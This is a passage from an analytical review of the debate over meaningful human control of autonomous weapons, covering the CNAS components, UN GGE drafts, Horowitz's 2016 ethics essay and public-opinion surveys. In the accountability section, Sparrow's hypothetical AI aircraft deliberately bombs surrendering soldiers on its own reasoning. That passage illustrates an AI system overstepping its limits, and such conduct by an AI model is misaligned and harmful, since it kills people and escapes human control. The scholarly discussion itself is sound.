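CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), delivered in Geneva on 15 April, was just as cautious. It presented the components as a description of control "in weapons today" and expressly left open whether the concept was useful or necessary, and whether the CCW should adopt it. It also says that the components describe control over weapons "that are not autonomous", which is hard to reconcile with the ship defences in the March survey.

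Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, treats the components as limited progress, because states would argue over "informed decisions", "sufficient information" and "proper training" instead of "meaningful" and "control". Crootof does not think this is fatal, because the law of war already relies on similarly vague terms. For example, it bans weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate". Campaigners thought this ruled out all anti-personnel landmines, while the United States argued that self-deactivating mines were not inherently unlawful. A vague rule excludes the extreme cases and lets states work out the rest through practice.

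Her objection on accountability is more damaging. All three components can be present, and the person responsible known, without a court being able to convict anyone. A well-trained operator with sufficient information might make an informed decision to deploy a well-tested weapon, which then behaves in an unforeseen way that results in a serious violation. International criminal law requires wilful action, and nobody acted wilfully, so nobody is criminally liable. Horowitz and Scharre had acknowledged that ensuring accountability across different scenarios needed more work. Crootof would close the gap with "war torts", a system of international liability that would also compensate victims.

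### Accepted practice as a standard

The weakness of drawing a standard from accepted practice is that the practice may not be good enough. If nobody objects to a weapon, that shows only that it has caused no controversy. Horowitz and Scharre's survey treats the class of defences that includes the Patriot as properly controlled, yet their own example of an accountability gap is the Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Roff and Moyes asked how far current practice should shape future expectations, given that human control over existing weapons already has limits. The standard could also fall over time. If armies field weapons with less human involvement and nobody stops them, those weapons become part of the practice used to set the next standard.

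Amoroso and Tamburrini start from duties instead. They argue that humans must be able to prevent a malfunctioning weapon from harming civilians, must remain criminally responsible for what it does, and must themselves make the decisions that affect people's lives. They call these the roles of "fail-safe actor", "accountability attractor" and "moral agency enactor". They would require a high level of human control by default, and allow exceptions only when states agree that less control is enough for a specific weapon and use. They share Heyns's doubts about supervising very fast machines, and add that people tend to trust a machine too much when their only role is to override it.

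Horowitz and Scharre start from existing practice for the same reasons they gave earlier for their definition of autonomous weapons. They argue that governments will not outlaw weapons they have long used, and that a standard most existing weapons fail cannot explain what is new about autonomy. *Defining "Meaningful Human Control" Over Autonomous Weapons*, their summary for the legal blog Just Security, calls the components "merely a starting point".

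Crootof also argues on humanitarian grounds that a commander who had to meet ICRAC's standard might have to send a piloted bomber instead of a precision-guided missile, putting both the crew and nearby civilians at greater risk. She proposes treating distinction, proportionality and precautions as a minimum, so that states may interpret human control in ways that add to these protections but never in ways that weaken them.

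The two methods give the same result for ship defences. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome when they protect people from incoming shells and missiles. The methods give different results for the Harpy, which Scharre counted in 2014 as one of only two fully autonomous weapons in existence, so there was little practice to study. Surveying practice can show that a proposed standard is too strict for weapons that everyone accepts, as ICRAC's was, but it is a poor way to find the right standard for weapons that hardly anyone has used.

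### From "appropriate levels" to "control and human judgment"

The Pentagon uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", while campaigners use "meaningful human control". In a 2014 briefing, Article 36 listed "appropriate" and "human judgement" among terms for the same or a similar concept. Crootof records that by 2016 the group preferred "meaningful" because the word is general, whereas what is "appropriate" varies with the context.

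In its December 2025 draft the GGE on LAWS combined the two vocabularies and made the dependence on context explicit. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons complied with international law. States should:

- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements;
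- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning;
- ensure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or neutralise itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The draft also covers realistic testing and training, much as the CNAS components do. Its limits on time and area go further than those components. They matter for the loitering munition because a shorter search over a smaller area leaves less time for the crew's information to go out of date. The provision on deactivation is a milder form of the ICRAC demand that Horowitz and Scharre rejected, since a weapon that nobody can recall could still satisfy it by destroying itself.

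Testing may be harder than the draft suggests. Sari observes in EJIL: Talk! that the combination of sensors and weapons in a network may change with the circumstances, and it is difficult to test a combination that nobody has yet specified.

By the summer of 2026, the restriction to military objects was gone. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed limiting the weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. A bus carrying troops, by contrast, is a lawful target only while it carries them, and it may no longer be doing so when the weapon strikes.

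In the last week of talks the chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer applied to "control". According to the United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate welcomed the change because the old phrase could be read as requiring ongoing human control over the system. Britain's delegate said that human mechanisms are only part of the control that compliance may require, but that the legal judgement must stay human. Greece, Canada and Panama preferred the original but could accept the new wording. Bonnie Docherty, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), urged states to attach "human" to both nouns.

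Delegates also argued over when people must exercise control. One proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the system's operation. Singapore's delegate replied that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Horowitz and Scharre had used the same kind of case. The ICRC's delegate said that existing law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon, but does require humans to control its effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack". This places control at the level of the individual attack, as Article 36 had, but treats it as part of existing law.

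In den Bosch used the new order when presenting the adopted report to the review conference's preparatory committee. According to the United Nations transcript, the presentation described a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law of armed conflict. The final revisions had also cut the provisions on ethics and reliability, so the report supports the moral and engineering concerns of 2015 less than the drafts did.

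The agreed wording left its legal role unsettled. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate stated shortly before the report's adoption that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL". Türkiye also understands that they do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Like Russia, it sees human control as a means of complying with existing law.

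Campaigners hope to turn the same language into new law. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in March, argues that accountability requires meaningful human control and urges states to base binding rules on the draft's elements on control. After the report's adoption, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called even the weakened text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Türkiye's delegate had said that nobody should use the text that way.

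## Horowitz's 2016 essay on the ethics of autonomous weapons

The 2015 papers described the moral objections to autonomous weapons without evaluating them. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016), Horowitz assessed three: that the weapons will fail or kill the wrong people, that nobody will be held accountable for what they do, and that killing by machine violates human dignity. He asked whether any of these raised new problems for just war theory, the tradition of moral thought about when states may go to war and how they may fight.

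The essay leaves out two legal arguments. One is that humanitarian law already requires a human to make every life-or-death decision. The other rests on the Martens Clause, a provision of the Hague Conventions that appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies.

Horowitz put each objection to three kinds of weapon. A munition is a missile or similar device that a person launches, such as the Harpy. A platform is a ship, aircraft or vehicle that picks targets and fires munitions at them. An operational system would stand in for commanders and their staff, planning a campaign and directing other forces, and might even decide whether to attack. His nine verdicts come out roughly as follows:

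| Objection | Munition | Platform | Operational system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure and discrimination | Mostly no worse than current weapons | Depends on the mission; patrolling for insurgents is much riskier than a confined war zone | Hard to predict, with possible large-scale harm |
| Accountability | Close or identical to semi-autonomous weapons | Puts the most strain on training and planning, but a gap is avoidable | "Real and significant risk of moral offloading" |
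| Dignity | Few questions beyond those of existing weapons | Depends on use; worse in cities than against ships and planes | The largest challenge, though its bearing on just war theory is unclear |

Concern rises from left to right, but Horowitz's examples suggest the level is only a rough guide. He worries more about a munition, a future cruise missile that loiters for days and hunts particular people, than about a platform, a South Korean sentry gun that points at the demilitarised zone. The two weapons differ in how long they search, over what area, and whom they are likely to meet there.

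### Failure and discrimination

Critics fear that autonomous weapons will confuse civilians with soldiers and behave erratically in conditions their programmers did not foresee. Horowitz adds that a machine's consistency can make it fragile, since it keeps following its program even when the program no longer fits the situation. If several countries deployed such weapons, their algorithms might also interact badly, as trading software did in the 2010 "flash crash". People also sometimes show restraint that the law does not require. A soldier may spare an enemy who seems about to surrender but is still a lawful target, while a robot would carry out its order.

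The best-known case for autonomous weapons comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech whose research had US Army funding. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he starts from the fact that human soldiers have kept committing atrocities through some 150 years of humanitarian law. He argues that a robot need not feel anger or panic, and that it need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It could also combine data from many sensors faster than a person can and report crimes by the soldiers it works alongside.

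Arkin also hopes that machines can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He argues that if robots eventually obey the law better than soldiers do, there may be a moral duty to use them.

This is a claim about what research might achieve. Arkin's laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation, and he listed discriminating between targets and recognising people *hors de combat* among the unsolved problems. He thought success was attainable, "but not soon and not easily". Elsewhere he limited the weapons to high-intensity wars between states and to specialised missions such as clearing rooms or countering snipers. He also supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, so his position is closer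 to that of some of his opponents than it usually appears in the debate.

Horowitz states the potential benefit more strongly, writing that autonomous weapons would almost certainly fire more accurately than people and "discriminate perfectly according to their programming". The last four words are an important qualification, because a robot that perfectly applies a poor description of a combatant will make the same mistake with every noncombatant who fits that description.

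In his 2013 report to the United Nations, Heyns accepts part of Arkin's case. He agrees that robots would not kill out of revenge or fear, and that a robot could wait to be fired on before shooting back. But he points out that even if each war killed fewer people, total deaths could rise if leaders who risk none of their own soldiers went to war more often. Horowitz also acknowledges this danger. Leaving aside machines that start wars themselves, it is the only problem he sees for the justice of going to war.

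Horowitz responds to the fear of unpredictable weapons by arguing that armed forces have little reason to deploy something that may not accomplish its mission. This is plausible in peacetime, but he and Scharre had written a year earlier that fear of falling behind a rival could make armies accept more risk. The essay does not explain why that pressure would be weaker here. Horowitz concedes that evidence was scarce because most of the weapons did not yet exist.

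In Horowitz's most useful example, the Harpy will destroy a radar whether it stands on a military base or on top of a school, so the person who launches it has to make sure that the target is lawful. A more advanced weapon might detect that the radar was on a hospital and not attack it. Horowitz calls such a weapon ethically preferable in some ways because it would discriminate better. But the machine would then be judging whether a target is lawful, which is what people who raise the dignity objection oppose, so improving discrimination in this way strengthens their objection.

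The conflict is less severe if the machine may only refuse attacks. Arkin's proposed "ethical governor" works this way, blocking any action that the software classifies as unlawful. Such a check could stop a Harpy from attacking a hospital and would not give it any new power to attack. The Harpy would still choose among radars that no person had picked out, so the check would not satisfy someone who thinks a human must decide on each target.

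### Who answers for a robot's crime

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow contributed most to the accountability objection. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks soldiers owe their enemies at least this much, because killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin".

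He then imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has made no targeting error and has reasons for what it does, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers who could stand trial:

- **The programmer.** This would be fair if the programmer had been negligent. But the makers may have warned buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns may make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
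- **The commanding officer.** An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target. If a machine really chooses its own targets, though, the officer's orders do not determine what it does, and punishing the officer becomes unfair.
- **The machine.** Responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires something that can suffer. A machine that could suffer in a morally serious way would be a person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone's life.

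Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too autonomous for their commanders to fully control but not autonomous enough to bear the blame themselves. Using the weapons would therefore be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

Sparrow's argument depends on a strong form of autonomy, in which a machine acts on something like its own beliefs and values. He admits that the sense in which such a machine "could" disobey its orders remains somewhat mysterious. He and Horowitz agree that fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons.

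Horowitz mainly replies that Sparrow's side treats the weapons as agents when they are tools. Whoever fires or activates one must make sure, as far as anyone can predict, that it will behave acceptably. Armed forces can train operators to understand the weapon and to feel personally accountable for using it. They can also hold the commander responsible for a robot's crimes, much as they do for a unit's crimes, or borrow from vicarious liability, under which one party is liable for another's acts.

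The comparison with a commander's unit is weaker than it looks. Heyns explains that commanders are traditionally responsible for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known it was planned and failed to prevent it, or if they did not punish it afterwards. A commander may be unable to foresee what complex software will do, and can't punish it. Heyns suggests other arrangements, such as naming the responsible person before an attack, dividing responsibility among several people, or requiring the weapons to record what they do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also rejects Sparrow's conclusion and looks to the military chain of command to assign responsibility.

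Horowitz concedes that it is arguably unfair to punish a commander for a malfunction that was not the commander's fault. He adds that a strict rule would at least encourage commanders to use the weapons only when they were confident in them. That may be good policy, and product liability often works in a similar way, but it accepts one side of Sparrow's dilemma instead of escaping it. The incentive also helps only with failures that a careful commander could have anticipated.

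He then points to 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery shot down allied aircraft and no one was personally held accountable for the malfunction. He asks whether autonomous weapons should have to meet a higher standard. But Sparrow accepts that wars produce accidents for which nobody can justly be blamed. He objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame, and one incident can't show whether the Patriot is such a weapon.

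The Patriot is also an odd example of an ordinary weapon, since it can fire automatically and in 2015 Horowitz and Scharre had cited the incident as a case of an accountability gap.

Horowitz separates this legal problem from "moral offloading", in which people stop feeling responsible for killing. He cites research that found similar rates of post-traumatic stress in drone pilots and cockpit pilots, which suggests that distance alone does not cause moral offloading. He expects it to be worst when an algorithm plans whole operations, because the humans involved might no longer see the casualties as their doing.

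### Dignity and the history of impersonal killing

Better engineering and clearer liability rules would not answer the dignity objection. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who helped found ICRAC, argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that machines ought not to make lethal decisions, however well they could make them.

Asaro begins his argument with courts. A defendant's right to due process is a right to have people consider the case, question whether a rule fits it, and hear an appeal. A program that reached the same verdicts more reliably would not satisfy this right, because human judgment is part of what makes the process just. Asaro applies the same reasoning to war. He argues that the principle of distinction requires telling civilians from combatants and also obliges someone to consider a person's life before taking it. An officer can delegate that duty only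 to another responsible human.

If software could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, Asaro would have armies use it to advise soldiers. He also notes that remotely operated weapons already take people out of danger, which removes much of the fear and stress that Arkin blames for war crimes. Arkin would need to show that machines do better than a calm, well-informed person with the same software, but most of his comparisons are with soldiers under fire.

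Heyns asks whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, including enemy fighters, even if autonomous weapons can comply with the law and would save lives on average. If it is wrong, he says, no other consideration can justify them. In his view, a person has to make the decision and take responsibility for each death, as part of human deliberation. Heyns also warns against holding robots only to the minimum standards set for soldiers, because people sometimes exceed those standards by showing mercy, which an army of machines built to meet the minimum would never do.

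Horowitz grants that this has moral force but argues that it may romanticise war. Soldiers know that they may die, and it is not obvious why being shot dead by a machine is worse than being bludgeoned or burned to death by a person. People have also long killed one another impersonally, and he cites the nearly 60,000 British casualties on the first day of the Somme and the firebombing of Tokyo as examples.

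These examples count against one version of the objection, that victims have a right to be killed only by someone who has considered them individually. Few of the men killed at the Somme died that way, since a gunner shelling a trench knew nothing about the people in it. Anyone who accepts artillery has already accepted that victims have no such right.

Comparisons with past warfare do much less to answer the view that impersonal killing is wrong whoever does it. The firebombing of Tokyo is hardly a model of acceptable warfare, so resembling it does not excuse a new weapon. Sparrow applies his own principle to existing weapons, arguing that anti-personnel mines and weapons of mass destruction are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. *Crimes of dispassion*, an article on systematic killing, likewise treats autonomous weapons as amplifying an existing wrong, which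 erodes the moral restraint of those who kill and the status of their victims.

Heyns writes that after the two world wars, the leaders who had personally made the main military decisions had seen what modern weapons could do, and they founded the United Nations to prevent another such war. He credits their sense of responsibility with helping to avert a global war since. Nuclear deterrence may explain the long peace just as well, but Heyns is still right that people who have made terrible decisions can regret them and change course.

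Philosophers have continued the argument in similar terms. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) accepted that the case for autonomous targeting was stronger than critics had allowed, at least for some uses, but still found such targeting unethical because it fails to respect the enemy. A reply, *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory. If the reply is right, consistency requires either tolerating the new weapons or condemning some old ones, but it doesn't determine which.

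The strength of the dignity objection depends largely on what the human has to decide. At the Somme, commanders chose to shell particular trenches, so a human decided on each attack, though not on each victim. Someone who sends a Harpy into a small area full of military radars has arguably done the same. Asaro asks for a considered human decision about the lives at stake "in each and every use of force", but how much one attack may include remains unresolved. The objection is most convincing when a weapon searches so wide an area that nobody has thought about the people it will find.

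### What the survey experiment can show

Horowitz addressed the public-conscience argument in a separate study, "Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate", published in *Research & Politics* in 2016. It built on a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, 55% opposed autonomous weapons and 53% supported the new campaign for a ban. Nearly 40% of all respondents were strongly opposed.

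Horowitz asked a similar question without any context, and 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Other respondents first read about different circumstances. Some read that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives and others that they were not, and some conditions concerned protecting American troops. Support rose significantly when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context and that it was "too early" to say the weapons violate the public conscience.

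Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objected that Horowitz had given people only reasons to approve of autonomous weapons, since none of his conditions mentioned malfunctions or civilian deaths. She also argued that a conscience is supposed to restrain people when breaking a rule would be useful, so some respondents who give way under pressure may still have a moral objection. When her respondents explained their views in their own words, opponents tended to cite moral principles, while most supporters wanted to protect American forces.

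In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) replied that he had been testing whether context changes opinion and had not claimed to measure the public conscience directly. He left out negative conditions because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, and he expected bad news about the weapons to increase that opposition. He acknowledged using a convenience sample, which does not represent the population, but noted that his baseline resembled Carpenter's.

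Neither survey can establish whether the weapons are wrong, since a majority can approve of something immoral. In the experiment, however, some respondents evidently changed their answers on hearing that the weapons work well. Anyone who held Heyns's view that no benefit could justify the weapons should not have done so, which means part of the opposition must rest on doubts about performance or need.

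Horowitz later studied this division directly. *Morally Opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2020) used two waves of a large American election survey and found that moral concerns persist, though the strength of people's moral convictions varies. Support does not seem to grow simply because people get used to AI. *COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies* reports that American support for autonomous weapons fell from 40.7% in 2018 to 31% in 2020.

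A later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China provided a rough test of Carpenter's missing condition. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises the experiment, in which respondents learned about the risk of hitting the wrong targets. This information affected support similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

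### The verdicts in 2026

Horowitz wrote that almost no autonomous platforms were in service and that no military seemed to be planning an autonomous version of the Reaper drone. The first claim already required an exception for the automatic guns that protect ships and bases. On the second, Sparrow had predicted in 2007 that jamming and the speed of combat would push armies to remove the human operator, whatever their plans at the time. Horowitz's judgments about platforms hold whether or not these claims are right, because those judgments depend on the mission, not on how many such weapons exist.

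Horowitz's conclusions about munitions hold best for a weapon that searches briefly for a narrow class of military objects. He assumes that the person launching the weapon has "presumably sufficient information", but this is disputed for munitions that can search for hours.

Horowitz's premise about operational systems has aged worst. In 2016 he knew of none, even in research, and found it hard to imagine armed forces trusting algorithms with planning except as an additional source of information. According to the Washington Post, a chatbot helped American forces pick out close to 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. It was advising people, which is far from running a campaign or selecting and engaging targets by itself, but it brought AI into work that Horowitz had assigned to his most remote category.

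One thousand targets in 24 hours averages one about every 86 seconds. Many officers can share the work, so the average is not a measure of how long anyone spent on a particular target. Still, it shows why formal human approval is weak evidence of human judgment. Sparrow had raised the same problem with fighter pilots who rely on a computer to label the aircraft around them, since it is unclear how far a pilot is to blame if the label is wrong. Asaro, who recommends advisory software, warned that a poorly trained person approving a list of targets under time pressure "may be no better than an automaton".

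Horowitz distinguished an algorithm that plans an operation from one that is a single input into human judgment, and he expected moral offloading only with the first. But people who routinely accept a machine's recommendations can end up letting it plan the operation without anyone deciding to delegate the planning, so his warning about operational systems already applies to some software that only gives advice.
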